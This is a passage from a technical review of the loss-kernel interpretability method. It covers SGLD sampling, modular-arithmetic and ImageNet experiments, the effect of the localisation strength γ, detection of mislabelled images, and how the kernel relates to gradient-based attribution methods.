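The probe distribution can't be sampled directly, so Adam and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added at every update. The estimate takes five steps.

1. Start C separate runs, called chains, at the trained weights w*.
2. Pick m training samples at random and update the weights:

   w ← w − (ε/2) [ (βn/m) Σ ∇ℓ(z; w) + γ(w − w*) ] + √ε ξ.

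The sum runs over the m samples, ε is now the step size, and ξ holds an independent standard normal number for each weight.
3. Repeat step 2 for b burn-in updates and discard the results, so that the chain can move away from its starting point.
4. Repeat step 2 another T times. After each update, compute and store the loss on every sample in the map.
5. For each pair of samples, subtract each sample's mean loss from its stored losses, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by CT − 1.

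The gradient in step 2 pushes the weights towards low training loss, the second term pulls them back to w*, and the noise keeps them moving. (The update printed in the paper omits β, but the paper's table of settings includes it.) Steps 4 and 5 use only losses, so they don't require storing a gradient for any sample, but each draw requires one pass over the whole collection.

With a very small step size, this procedure should produce draws from the probe distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the known proofs of this don't cover neural networks. The proofs typically assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the distance travelled. In a network of N layers without activation functions, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than that. For such losses, the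 full-data version of the algorithm can diverge.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested the samplers on networks of this linear type, for which the exact local learning coefficient is known. Five algorithms recovered useful local information in networks with up to about 100 million weights. The best was a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. These results are reassuring about estimates of the coefficient, which is a single number per network, but the benchmark didn't test estimates of the millions of separate covariances in a kernel matrix.

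For the arithmetic experiment, Adam and colleagues used 30 chains with 800 draws each, a burn-in of 200 steps, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 30,000 and nβ = 500. In a direction where the average training loss has curvature h, the loss term holds the weights in place with strength 500h and the Gaussian term with strength 30,000, so the loss term is stronger only where h exceeds 60. In flatter directions, the probe distribution is close to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.006 per weight. The low-loss region's effect on this kernel therefore depends on how many directions have h above 60, which the paper doesn't report. Computing the kernel with Gaussian noise alone and comparing it with this one would show the size of that effect.

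Successive draws are also far from independent. In a flat direction, each update moves a weight only 0.3 per cent of the way back to its trained value, so a displacement takes about 230 steps to halve. By this estimate, a chain of 800 draws is equivalent to only a few independent draws, and all 30 chains together to about a hundred. With a hundred independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses typically differs from zero by about 0.1.

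The paper's text gives the total as 30,000 draws after burn-in, but 30 chains of 800 draws make 24,000. Adding each chain's 200 burn-in steps gives 30,000, so the reported total probably includes them by mistake. The difference is too small to affect the results.

### Samples that depend on separate weights

Adam and colleagues prove that the kernel is zero for two tasks that a network handles with entirely separate weights. Divide the weights into two sets, w_A and w_B, and the training samples into two tasks. Assume that the loss on every sample of task A depends only on w_A and the loss on every sample of task B only on w_B. The total loss is then a sum, L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B). The squared distance from the trained weights is also a sum of one part for each set. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

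p(w) = p_A(w_A) · p_B(w_B).

The two sets of weights are therefore independent under the probe distribution, so a loss that depends only on w_A has zero covariance with one that depends only on w_B.

Because the assumption covers the whole training set, a nonzero kernel value doesn't prove that two samples use the same weights. Suppose the loss on one sample depends only on w₁ and the loss on another only on w₂, but other training samples constrain the sum w₁ + w₂. A draw with a high w₁ then tends to have a low w₂. If the probability of a draw is proportional to exp(−½[(w₁ + w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²]), the two weights have a correlation of −0.5, and so do two losses that rise in proportion to them.

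Two losses can have zero covariance even when they depend on the same weights. An example is the pair 1 + w₁ + w₂ and 1 + w₁ − w₂, with small independent noise of equal size in both weights. Noise in w₁ moves the losses in the same direction, while noise in w₂ moves them in opposite directions. These effects cancel, so the covariance is zero. Zero covariance can still be interpreted as separate dependence here if w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ are used as the coordinates, since each loss then depends on only one of them. Adam and colleagues expect that real networks would need a similar change of coordinates, because the same weights often serve several purposes.

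No change of coordinates helps with the losses 1 + w and w². Both depend on the same weight w, but for any distribution of w symmetric around zero, their covariance is the average of w³, which is zero. This is because moving w away from zero in either direction raises the second loss, while only an increase in w raises the first. Kreer and colleagues note, in a different context, that under a Gaussian every covariance between an odd and an even term of this kind is zero.

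Zero does mean separation in one situation, when each of two samples is exactly at the minimum of its own loss. Around the trained weights, the losses then rise as ½wᵀH_A w and ½wᵀH_B w, and no direction lowers either of them. Under noise with variance s² in every weight, the covariance is ½s⁴ tr(H_A H_B). This is never negative, and it is zero only if some rotation of the coordinates makes the two losses depend on separate sets of them. A near-zero value is therefore better evidence of separation for samples that the network fits almost perfectly. A classifier never quite reaches this situation, because its loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, which still has a slope whenever the probability is below 1.

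### Addition and division modulo 97

To test the prediction of zero covariance, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. Modulo 97, a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The researchers gave the two operations separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms, so the number 5 in an addition and the number 5 in a division were different tokens. The network reached perfect accuracy on its training set.

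A UMAP of the normalised kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, shows one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small satellite for divisions of zero. Covariances between inputs from the same task varied widely and included many large values, while those between inputs from different tasks had a narrow, roughly normal distribution around zero.

Zero divided by anything is zero, so the network can answer the inputs in the satellite from the first number alone. These inputs make up about 1 per cent of the divisions, or some 50 points. Their shared answer is not enough to explain the satellite, because every other answer belongs to just as many divisions and none of those groups forms a separate cluster.

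Adam and colleagues also report that a single axis separates the tasks with a ROC-AUC of 0.931. This is the ranking probability Lin used to score grammatical properties, and here it means that about 7 in 100 pairs with one input from each task are in the wrong order along the axis. The axis is the first principal component of how much each sample's loss changes under the noise. The caption refers to expected changes, but these would give only one number per sample and no components to find, so the vectors presumably contain one value per draw. Depending on how the researchers normalised the vectors, the axis could partly reflect that the noise disturbs one task more than the other, which would not show that the tasks depend on different weights.

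The main weakness of the test is that the two tasks use separate vocabularies. Each task has its own embedding vectors for reading numbers and its own output vectors for producing answers. Noise in those vectors affects mainly one task, so the losses within that task vary together even if the layers in between treat both tasks alike. Adam and colleagues describe a similar effect with labels. After ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network, they could recover the inputs' labels perfectly, because noise in the weights that produce a label shifts the loss on all samples with that label at once. An untrained transformer with two vocabularies might therefore also give two clusters. Lin's study of modular addition compared the trained network with the untrained one and found that half of the structure was there before training. Adam and colleagues report no such comparison for arithmetic.

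The near-zero covariances between tasks are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the two clusters are. The noise also reaches the attention and MLP weights, which both tasks must use. If the tasks relied on these weights in the same way, noise that harmed one would tend to harm the other, and the covariances between tasks would tend to be positive. Separate mechanisms would produce a narrow distribution around zero, with the remaining spread due to the limited number of draws. However, cancelling effects would produce the same distribution, and Adam and colleagues say that they don't understand the network well enough to tell whether its mechanisms are really separate.

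A stricter version of the test would use one vocabulary for both tasks and mark the operation with a sign, so that addition and division share their embedding and output vectors. One could also keep the trained network and add noise only to the layers between the embedding and the output. Kreer and colleagues did something similar with their language models, varying only the attention weights in most experiments.

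## The loss kernel on ImageNet

In the modular-arithmetic test, Adam and colleagues had deliberately kept the two tasks apart. They then applied the loss kernel to InceptionV1, whose groupings nobody knew in advance. InceptionV1 is the image classifier behind the activation atlas and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

The kernel covers 10,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet's validation set. The sampling used the full training set and ran 15 SGLD chains, keeping 500 draws from each after 100 steps of burn-in. The computation took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

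The ImageNet experiment uses a γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, of 4,000 and an nβ of 20. With these settings, the loss term is stronger than the pull only in directions where the average training loss has a curvature above 200. In flatter directions, the draws are close to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.016 per weight. Each update moves a displaced weight a tenth of the way back to its trained value, much faster than in the arithmetic test, so the 7,500 draws are equivalent to roughly 800 independent ones. With that many independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses is typically off by about 0.035. Each image has 9,999 possible neighbours, and about 30 of them would have a correlation above 0.1 by chance, so a neighbour is credible only if its correlation is well above 0.1.

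### Why photographs with the same label vary together

Noise in the last layer's weights for "goldfish" shifts the loss on every goldfish photograph at once. This is the label effect mentioned with the arithmetic test. Because of this effect, Adam and colleagues found that a high correlation between two images with the same label is often spurious.

The effect doesn't depend on training. An untrained network gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, so an image's residual is −0.999 for its own label and 0.001 for every other class. Under small noise in the last layer, the covariance between two images' losses is proportional to the inner product of their residuals times the inner product of their activations entering that layer. The cosine between the two residuals is 1 if the labels match and −0.001 if they don't. This explains why ten SGLD steps on an untrained model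 were enough to recover the labels perfectly.

To keep the effect out of their maps, they exclude links between images with the same label from UMAP's neighbour search. Two goldfish photographs can still end up next to each other, but only because they have similar neighbours in other classes.

The deletion changes the map but not the kernel. Noise in the last layer still adds to the variance of every loss, and normalising divides by the square roots of those variances. Suppose this noise accounts for half the variance of two losses from different classes, and the remaining parts of the losses have a correlation of 0.8. Their normalised kernel value is then about 0.4. The noise's share of the variance probably differs from image to image, which would also change the order of each image's neighbours. Holding the last layer fixed during sampling would avoid the problem, much as Michaud and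 colleagues left the embedding gradients out of their clustering.

For small noise, the artefact tends to separate similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, so it does not explain why they sit together on the map. Suppose the network sees one photograph of each breed and gives each a probability of 0.6 for its own breed and 0.4 for the other. Their residuals over the two breeds are (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.4), and the inner product is −0.32. The activations entering InceptionV1's last layer are never negative, so noise in that layer tends to push the two losses in opposite directions. Whatever brings different breeds together on the map has to outweigh this effect, and it most likely comes from earlier layers.

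### Animals, things and produce

The broadest division on the UMAP plot separates animals from things, with produce (fruit and vegetables) in a transitional region between them. A large cluster of domesticated animals, many of them dogs, leads to primates and then birds. Diapsids (the group that includes lizards and snakes), crustaceans and insects form separate groups nearby. Among the things, musical instruments and cars each have their own region.

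UMAP is weak evidence for how groups are arranged, so the position of produce between animals and things is tentative until someone compares produce's average correlation with each group.

Adam and colleagues also show the matrix with the images sorted by their labels' positions in WordNet, the hierarchical database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. The sorted matrix has blocks of high correlation that resemble those in a table of distances within the hierarchy. Each class has about ten images, so it fills only a 10-by-10 square in a matrix 10,000 images wide. The visible blocks must therefore come from correlations between different classes, which the label artefact doesn't explain.

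The nearest neighbours of individual images suggest which features the correlations depend on. A fluffy fur coat has fluffy animals among its top five neighbours, so texture can outweigh category. Other images share a shape with their neighbours, such as round objects or lines at the same angle, or a layout, such as a cluttered room. Some share both colour and category with their neighbours. Dark brown dogs match other dark dogs, light brown dogs match light ones, and electronic devices on a white background match one another.

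The researchers selected these examples, but an appendix shows the top 15 neighbours of randomly chosen reference images. According to the appendix, the researchers computed the kernel for 2,500 inputs, compared with 10,000 in the rest of the paper, so the random examples may come from a separate, smaller run.

### Measuring agreement with WordNet

To measure how well the neighbours follow the hierarchy, Adam and colleagues use a score that they call taxonomic lift. For each image, they take the 30 most correlated images with a different label. They then count how often a neighbour's label falls under the same WordNet node as the image's own label, at a chosen depth below the root, and divide by how often this happens in the data set as a whole:

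lift = (share of neighbours under the same node) / (share of all pairs under the same node).

If 12 of the 30 neighbours of a terrier photograph are other dogs, and dogs make up 10 per cent of the collection, the lift for the node "dog" is (12/30)/0.1 = 4. If 27 of the neighbours are animals, and animals make up 45 per cent of the collection, the lift for "animal" is (27/30)/0.45 = 2.

The lower score belongs to the nearly perfect match because broad labels have a lower maximum lift. If all 30 neighbours were animals, the lift for "animal" would be only 2.2, whereas the lift for "dog" could reach 10. At the root, which every label shares, the lift is always 1. Lift therefore tends to rise with depth, even if the neighbours match broad groups better than narrow ones.

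On InceptionV1, the lift was above 1, so neighbours in the kernel share WordNet nodes more often than they would by chance. The lift peaked at intermediate depths and fell towards the root and towards the most specific nodes. Adam and colleagues attribute the drop at specific nodes to the small number of classes under each one, which leaves few candidates once they exclude images with the same label.

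They also report that the lift was higher for images whose labels lie deep in the hierarchy, and interpret this as stronger cohesion among specific classes. This is hard to judge because the numerator of the paper's formula covers only images with labels at a given depth, while the denominator covers all images. Suppose dogs make up a tenth of the collection and no other node at the same depth is large. Randomly picked neighbours of a dog photograph would then share its node 10 per cent of the time, while random pairs from the whole collection would share a node at that depth only a little over 1 per cent of the time. The formula would therefore give random neighbours of dogs a lift of nearly 10. If the researchers computed the lift as printed, they would need to subtract this effect before comparing curves for different label depths.

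Training treats the 1,000 classes as unordered and does not use the WordNet hierarchy. Even so, a lift above 1 is a modest finding, because almost any reasonable measure of visual similarity would produce one. Dogs look more like other dogs than like trucks.

### Colour or taxonomy

The map changes with γ. Adam and colleagues repeated the sampling at several values of γ, using 5 chains of 1,200 draws. To measure the effect of colour, they averaged the red, green and blue values over each image, grouped the images by average colour, and computed the lift for sharing a group.

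At low γ, neighbours matched mainly in colour. At γ = 100, this was especially clear among the 30 least correlated images, where blue images had markedly low correlations with orange ones. As γ rose, the colour lift fell and the lift for WordNet nodes rose sharply. Among animals, images close together in the hierarchy became relatively more correlated than images further apart. The UMAP pictures also changed from broad regions of similar colour and texture to tight groups of related classes.

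The table compares three of the settings. The two middle columns follow from γ and nβ = 20, and the last is an estimate for flat directions based on the step size.

| γ | Noise per weight in flat directions | Curvature at which the loss term equals the pull | Equivalent independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,300 | 0.028 | 65 | 400 |
| 4,000 (main map) | 0.016 | 200 | 800 |

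Part of the change could come from the small number of draws. With only about 30 independent draws, an estimated correlation is typically off by 0.18, and errors of that size would weaken any agreement with WordNet. They wouldn't group images by colour, though, so the colour grouping at low γ is probably a real effect of larger noise. Large noise in the first layers may cause it by changing how strongly the network responds to particular colours, which then affects every later layer.

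Kernels computed at high values of γ, between 900 and 1,500, agree closely with one another, with a CKA close to 1. Adam and colleagues conclude that the kernel is robust to the exact value of γ in this range. However, two kernels with a CKA near 1 can still give different lists of nearest neighbours, and the main map uses γ = 4,000, which is well above the range.

They also used CKA to check convergence, comparing the kernel after a given number of steps with the kernel from all the steps. Higher γ led to faster convergence. But the partial kernel shares draws with the final one, so the score must reach 1 by the end, whether or not the final kernel is accurate. Comparing kernels from two separate sets of chains would be a fairer check.

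### Which map is the network's own

Agreement with WordNet can't settle which map describes the network better, because WordNet records how people classify things, and a network may really rely on colour. The high-γ map looks more sensible, but that isn't enough reason to prefer it. The paper also doesn't explain why the main map uses γ = 4,000. If the researchers chose that value because the map matched WordNet well, the match is weaker evidence about the network.

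Agreement between the high-γ kernels also doesn't show that they give the most informative description of the network. As γ grows, the draws stay closer to the trained weights, until each loss changes almost in proportion to the noise. The kernels must then approach a common limit, in which only the loss gradients at the trained weights matter. This would happen for any network with smooth losses.

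A better criterion is whether the network still works under the draws. Weights in this kind of image classifier are often only a few hundredths in size, so noise of 0.10 could overwhelm many of them. If the network's accuracy collapses at γ = 100, the colour map describes damaged networks near the trained one. The paper doesn't report accuracy under the draws for any γ, though it would have been easy to measure.

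Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that this is a serious problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used the same kind of probe distribution to estimate local learning coefficients, though they didn't test the loss kernel itself. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws followed the Gaussian prior, and the loss term had no noticeable effect on them.

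To avoid this, Ji and colleagues defined an explicit region in which the model still behaves almost as before. Among other conditions, its accuracy may change by at most 2 percentage points, and no block of weights may move by more than half its typical size. They added noise to one attention head or MLP at a time. All 256 draws stayed inside the region in 99.96 per cent of cases when the noise was 2.5 per cent of the typical weight size, but in only 52 per cent of cases when it was 20 per cent.

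If InceptionV1 behaves similarly, no value of γ gives exactly the sample described in the theory, made up of different weights that fit the data equally well. A high-γ map would show how the losses respond to small, nearly unstructured noise around the trained weights. It would still describe the trained network, but the low-loss region would contribute little to it. A low-γ map would depend more on the wider loss landscape and less on the network that people use.

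Draws that go further may still be useful. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared learning-coefficient estimates with how well a linear probe predicted the distance to the last unclosed bracket. Estimates from far-ranging SGLD draws tracked the probe's improvement over training (partial correlation of 0.46), while none of the strictly local measurements did. Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous rule for choosing γ and β, and suggest using them to examine influence at different scales.

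On this view, a colour map and a taxonomic map can both correctly describe how the losses respond to noise of different sizes. The high-γ map is better for studying how the finished network classifies photographs, because its draws stay closer to that network. Claims about a map should still state its γ, and a group is more trustworthy if it persists across a range of γ values that preserve accuracy than if it appears at only one.

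### Mislabelled photographs

Adam and colleagues also tested whether the kernel responds to a known change in the training data. They gave 1,000 randomly chosen training images wrong labels and trained InceptionV1 on ImageNet until it converged. A network can't predict a wrong label from features the image shares with other images in the labelled class, so it has to memorise the image. The researchers expected a memorised answer to need more precise weights, which would make its loss vary more when noise is added to the weights.

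The mean self-covariance, which is the variance of an image's loss over the draws, was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. The paper reports "an ROC of 95.8" for detecting mislabelled images by this variance. This presumably means an area under the ROC curve of 0.958, so if one mislabelled image and one other image were picked at random, the mislabelled one would have the higher variance about 96% of the time.

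This is a strong separation, but the paper has no baseline that uses the loss itself. The variance is more useful if the network had memorised the wrong labels, because the losses on those images would then be low and a search for high losses would miss them. Otherwise, one pass through the data would find the images by their high losses, without any sampling. High-loss images also tend to have large loss gradients and therefore high variance, so the two scores could mostly measure the same thing. Adam and colleagues don't report the losses on the mislabelled images, which would show which case applies.

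A score of 0.958 would also leave many correctly labelled images to sort through in a search of the whole training set. For example, a detector with roughly this score could find 90 per cent of the wrong labels while flagging about 12 per cent of the correct ones. Among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, it would flag about 900 mislabelled images and more than 150,000 correctly labelled ones.

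In the UMAP plot, the mislabelled images formed a distinct cluster. This is harder to explain than their high variance, because randomly chosen images with wrong labels have no subject in common. If the network memorised them, noise may destroy many memorised answers at once, so the losses on those images rise together. If it didn't, noise that makes the network less confident would raise the loss on correctly labelled images and lower it on mislabelled ones, which would also separate the two groups. In both cases, images that look nothing alike can be neighbours because noise affects the network's answers on them in the same way. Some groups on the main map could form for a similar reason, such as photographs that are all hard to classify.

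### The map during training

This experiment also tested an untrained network, a control the arithmetic experiment lacked. With same-label links removed, the untrained network's kernel had essentially no structure apart from a few outliers, which Adam and colleagues leave for later study. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the animal and object groups.

The researchers computed the kernel at several points in training and drew each map with the same UMAP settings.

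| Training step | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no structure |
| 710 | A weak gradient from animals to things |
| 1,388 | Coherent clusters, with dogs among the first |
| 3,290 | Many separate subgroups |
| 5,298 | The fully formed map |

Broad groups thus appeared before narrow ones. Dogs may have appeared early because ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dog breeds, so training steps that help the network recognise dogs in general lower the loss on a large share of the images. This explanation would agree with Minniti and colleagues, who found that networks tend to learn widely used skills earlier.

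The evidence for the order in which groups appear is mostly visual. A finer group could exist in the kernel before it shows up as a separate island in the UMAP plot, especially if sampling error hides small differences between correlations. Computing taxonomic lift at every checkpoint, separately for broad and narrow nodes, would test the order without relying on the plots.

### Missing comparisons and later work

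The paper doesn't compare the loss kernel with an activation or gradient kernel on these images, so it can't show that sampling thousands of weight settings reveals anything that a method that needs less compute would miss. Such a comparison would be especially informative at γ = 4,000, where the loss kernel may be close to the cosine of loss gradients. Adam and colleagues call the relationship between their kernel and activation similarity an open question. They also emphasise that the kernel measures correlation, not causation, and recommend using it to find hypotheses that more targeted experiments can test.

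The nearest comparison is by Kreer and colleagues, who used normalised loss covariances to find influential training images for InceptionV1 on ImageNet. They compared the results with those of EK-FAC, the classical influence function from their retraining tests. For a photograph of a terrier, both methods selected other terriers, and for several images they selected some of the same training photographs. Kreer and colleagues describe this as convergent validity, but they compare the rankings only by example. The study also isn't independent of the loss-kernel paper, because Adam, Furman and Hoogland co-wrote both.

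As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the ImageNet map. *Path-Integrated Loss-Gradient Kernels* (Pyle, Patel and Sahs, 2026) takes a related approach to similarity and auditing, using kernels built from loss gradients. A direct test would compute the loss kernel, the cosine of loss gradients and an activation kernel for the same 10,000 validation images, exclude same-label pairs from all three, and compare their taxonomic and colour lifts.

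## How the kernels are related and where they disagree

The loss kernel samples many weight settings around a trained network, while the gradient kernels use only derivatives at the trained weights. But for small weight changes, the loss kernel reduces to a gradient kernel that counts some directions more than others. Kreer and colleagues derived this approximation to relate their Bayesian influence function to the classical one. The approximation also helps predict when two kernels will give similar maps.

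### A Gaussian approximation to the loss kernel

Let w* be the trained weights and δ = w − w* a small displacement from them. Assume that w* is a minimum of the summed training loss L, and let H be the Hessian of L there. The gradient of L is zero at a minimum, so

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½δᵀHδ.

Substituting this into the probe distribution gives

p(w) ∝ exp(−½δᵀ(βH + γI)δ),

which is a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance matrix S = (βH + γI)⁻¹. To first order, the loss on a sample z changes by g(z)·δ, where g(z) is its loss gradient. The covariance of two such changes is

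K(z, z′) ≈ g(z)ᵀ S g(z′).

The value of γ determines which familiar kernel the loss kernel resembles. When γ is much larger than β times every curvature, S is close to I/γ, so the loss kernel is approximately the inner product of the loss gradients divided by γ, and normalising it gives their cosine. When γ is much smaller than β times every curvature, S is close to H⁻¹/β, which gives the symmetric form of the influence function.

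The small-γ limit exists only if H is invertible. In a direction without curvature, S has the entry 1/γ, which grows without bound as γ shrinks. The draws then spread so far that the quadratic approximation becomes inaccurate, and the formula no longer describes the kernel.

### Why stiff directions count for less

Suppose a network has two weights and H = diag(9, 0), so the training loss curves sharply in the first direction and not at all in the second. With β = 1 and γ = 1, S = diag(0.1, 1). Suppose also that three samples have the loss gradients A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 1).

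B's gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with both A's and C's. In the loss kernel, A and B have a covariance of 0.1 and self-similarities of 0.1 and 1.1, so their normalised similarity is 0.1/√(0.1 × 1.1) = 0.30. For B and C it is 1/√(1.1 × 1) = 0.95. B is therefore much closer to C than to A in the loss kernel, although its gradient lies midway between theirs.

| γ | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of B and C |
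|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first direction is stiff, meaning that the training loss rises quickly along it. The probe distribution therefore varies little in that direction, with a standard deviation of 0.32 compared with 1 in the other. A and B are both sensitive to the first weight, but it varies too little to make their losses rise and fall together. Influence functions also discount stiff directions.

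The curvature of L is the sum of the curvatures of all the training losses, so a direction is often stiff because many samples depend on it. Discounting stiff directions therefore gives less weight to what most of the data has in common and more weight to what the rest of the data constrains only loosely.

This may explain why different kernels do best on different tests. In the class tests of Hanawa and colleagues, the cosine of loss gradients did far better than influence functions, even normalised ones. When Kreer and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10, the methods that account for curvature did better than plain gradient similarity. If the directions that separate the classes are stiff, weighting by curvature would discount much of what makes two cat photographs similar. The neighbours would look less plausible to a person but could still be better at predicting the effect of changing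 the data. Measuring the curvature along those directions could test this explanation. The benefit of accounting for curvature is less clear for language models, since EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient similarity on Pythia-14M.

### When gradients are small

The first-order formula gives zero for samples whose loss gradients are zero, even if noise in the weights changes their losses a great deal. Including the Hessian H_z of each sample's own loss gives

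K(z, z′) ≈ g(z)ᵀ S g(z′) + ½ tr(H_z S H_z′ S).

Kreer and colleagues derive both terms. As γ grows, the gradient term shrinks as 1/γ and the curvature term as 1/γ², so stronger localisation increases the relative weight of the gradient term. When the gradients are nonzero, the formula omits products of one sample's gradient and the other's third derivatives, which are of the same order as the curvature term.

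When gradients are small, the curvature term is important for squared error but not necessarily for a classifier. Suppose a network's output is linear in its weights, and weight noise gives the output a standard deviation of s. For the squared error ½(f − y)² with residual r, the gradient contributes r²s² to the variance of the loss and the curvature ½s⁴. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the curvature term is about 12 times as large as the gradient term.

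For a classifier with two classes, let s be the standard deviation of the margin and p the probability of the correct label. The gradient term contributes (1 − p)²s² and the curvature term contributes ½p²(1 − p)²s⁴, so the curvature term is ½p²s² times the gradient term. At s = 0.5, the curvature term is at most one eighth of the gradient term, however confident the network is, because the gradient and the curvature both shrink as p approaches 1. The curvature term overtakes the gradient term only when s is above about 1.4, and by then further terms matter too. Measuring how much a classifier's logits vary across the draws can therefore help determine whether its loss kernel contains more than gradient similarity.

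### A common form

Most kernels in this report can be written as v(z)ᵀMv(z′), where v(z) is a vector for sample z and M is a matrix that weights the directions.

| Kernel | v(z) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Activation kernel | Activations at one layer | I |
| Tangent kernel | Output gradient | I |
| Loss-gradient kernel | Loss gradient | I |
| Symmetric influence function | Loss gradient | H⁻¹ |
| TRAK without its last factor | Shortened output gradient | (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ |
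| Loss kernel, to first order | Loss gradient | (βH + γI)⁻¹ |

Two kernels can thus disagree because they describe the samples with different vectors or weight the same vectors differently. Work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, uses the same form. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), most gradient-based attribution methods for these models compare a training sample with a query through an inner product of gradients that accounts for curvature.

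The weighting can change a map even if it leaves the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix alone. In their study of superconductors, Kaplan and colleagues approximate the Hessian by JᵀJ, where each row of J is the output gradient of one training sample. They then use the identity

J(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = K(K + λI)⁻¹,

where K is the tangent kernel matrix. The left side is the tangent kernel reweighted by curvature. It has the same eigenvectors as K, but every eigenvalue κ becomes κ/(κ + λ).

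Kaplan and colleagues therefore treat the tangent kernel as a label-independent proxy for influence, but its distances can be very different from those of the influence kernel. They report that fewer than ten of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues lie between 10⁶ and 10⁹. With λ = 10⁵, for example, an eigenvalue of 10⁹ would become 0.9999 and one of 10⁶ would become 0.91, so a thousandfold difference would almost disappear. The two dimensions that capture 92 per cent of the variance in their map would no longer stand out. Their map is evidence about the tangent kernel, and a map of influence could look quite different.

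### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility uses the covariance behind the loss kernel to study part of a network. Its definition requires a component C, such as a group of weights, and a quantity φ_C that measures how the loss depends on C. The susceptibility of C to a sample x is 1/β times the rate at which the average of φ_C under the probe distribution changes as x gets more weight in the data. Like the Bayesian influence function, the susceptibility is a negative covariance, in this case between φ_C and the loss on x, apart from a term that is the same for every sample. Each sample then has one susceptibility per component, and this list can serve as its feature vector.

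If φ_C is the training loss with only the weights in C allowed to vary, its gradient is zero at a minimum, so the gradient term of the approximation vanishes and the response depends on curvature and higher-order terms. Susceptibilities can therefore contain information that no reweighting of loss gradients would recover.

Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, tested the method on finite automata, programs whose structure they knew exactly. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and switches between a few states. Each automaton had to decide whether a string contained an A or a 0. Some used separate intermediate states for accepted and rejected strings, and others used the same states for both.

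If an automaton has separate states, its table of susceptibilities provably has two blocks of rank at most 2, so every row of such a block is a linear combination of the same two rows. Numerical estimates agreed with this. The converse also held for the automata examined, so the ranks identified exactly which of them kept the states separate.

This is stronger evidence than agreement with human categories, because the structure is known and the theorem specifies in advance what to look for. However, the automata in the example have only five states, and a neural network has far more parts than that. Each point on the accompanying UMAP is one of 38,019 automata rather than a sample, so the experiment doesn't test whether neighbouring samples are related.

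### What the approximation implies for the ImageNet map

The ImageNet map of Adam and colleagues matched WordNet better when the pull towards the trained weights was strong, which also brings the kernel closer to plain gradient similarity. With the main map's settings, γ = 4,000 and nβ = 20, a direction in which the average training loss has a curvature of 20 gets 91 per cent of the weight of a flat direction. This falls to 50 per cent at a curvature of 200 and 9 per cent at 2,000. The main map should therefore resemble a map made from the cosine similarity of loss gradients, unless the gradients lie mostly in directions of very high curvature.

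This will stay unsettled until someone compares the two maps directly. Adam and colleagues don't report the curvatures, and small changes in many weights could together change the logits enough to make the first-order approximation inaccurate.

The answer affects whether sampling is worth the computation. If the first-order approximation holds and the noise is the same in all directions, each draw measures g(z)·δ, a random projection of the sample's gradient, which is also how TRAK shortens gradients. By the earlier estimate, the main map's draws are equivalent to about 800 independent ones, or to gradients shortened to about 800 numbers. The researchers ran every image through the network 7,500 times to get them, whereas computing an image's gradient directly takes one forward and one backward pass.

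Adam and colleagues acknowledge that one could also turn classical influence functions into a symmetric kernel, but argue that such a kernel would lack the justification that singular learning theory gives the loss kernel. Where the Gaussian approximation is accurate, the two kernels are almost the same function, so this justification makes no practical difference. The case for the loss kernel depends on settings where the approximation fails and the extra information the loss kernel captures is useful.

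### Comparing methods on the same models

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) directly compared twelve ways of scoring similarity in language models, though not the loss kernel. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on each of five data sets, then compared the scores on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

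Four of the methods used loss gradients, including one that multiplied them by the inverse Hessian. Three used the model's internal states: the last token's activations in the final layer, the average of that layer's activations over all tokens, and a summary of the attention patterns. Two used embeddings from separate text models, and three measured word overlap.

CKA was high among the gradient methods and between the two embeddings, but mostly low between methods that used different kinds of information. This pattern was fairly stable across models and data sets, so a map of documents made from gradients will usually differ from one made from activations. The three methods that used internal states formed a less distinct group, so the choice of position or activation also affects the map.

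Schoenegger and Roth then tested whether one method's scores could predict another's rankings. For each test document, they drew random pairs of training documents and used the difference in one method's scores to predict which document the other method ranked higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. Among the other pairs, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 0.65.

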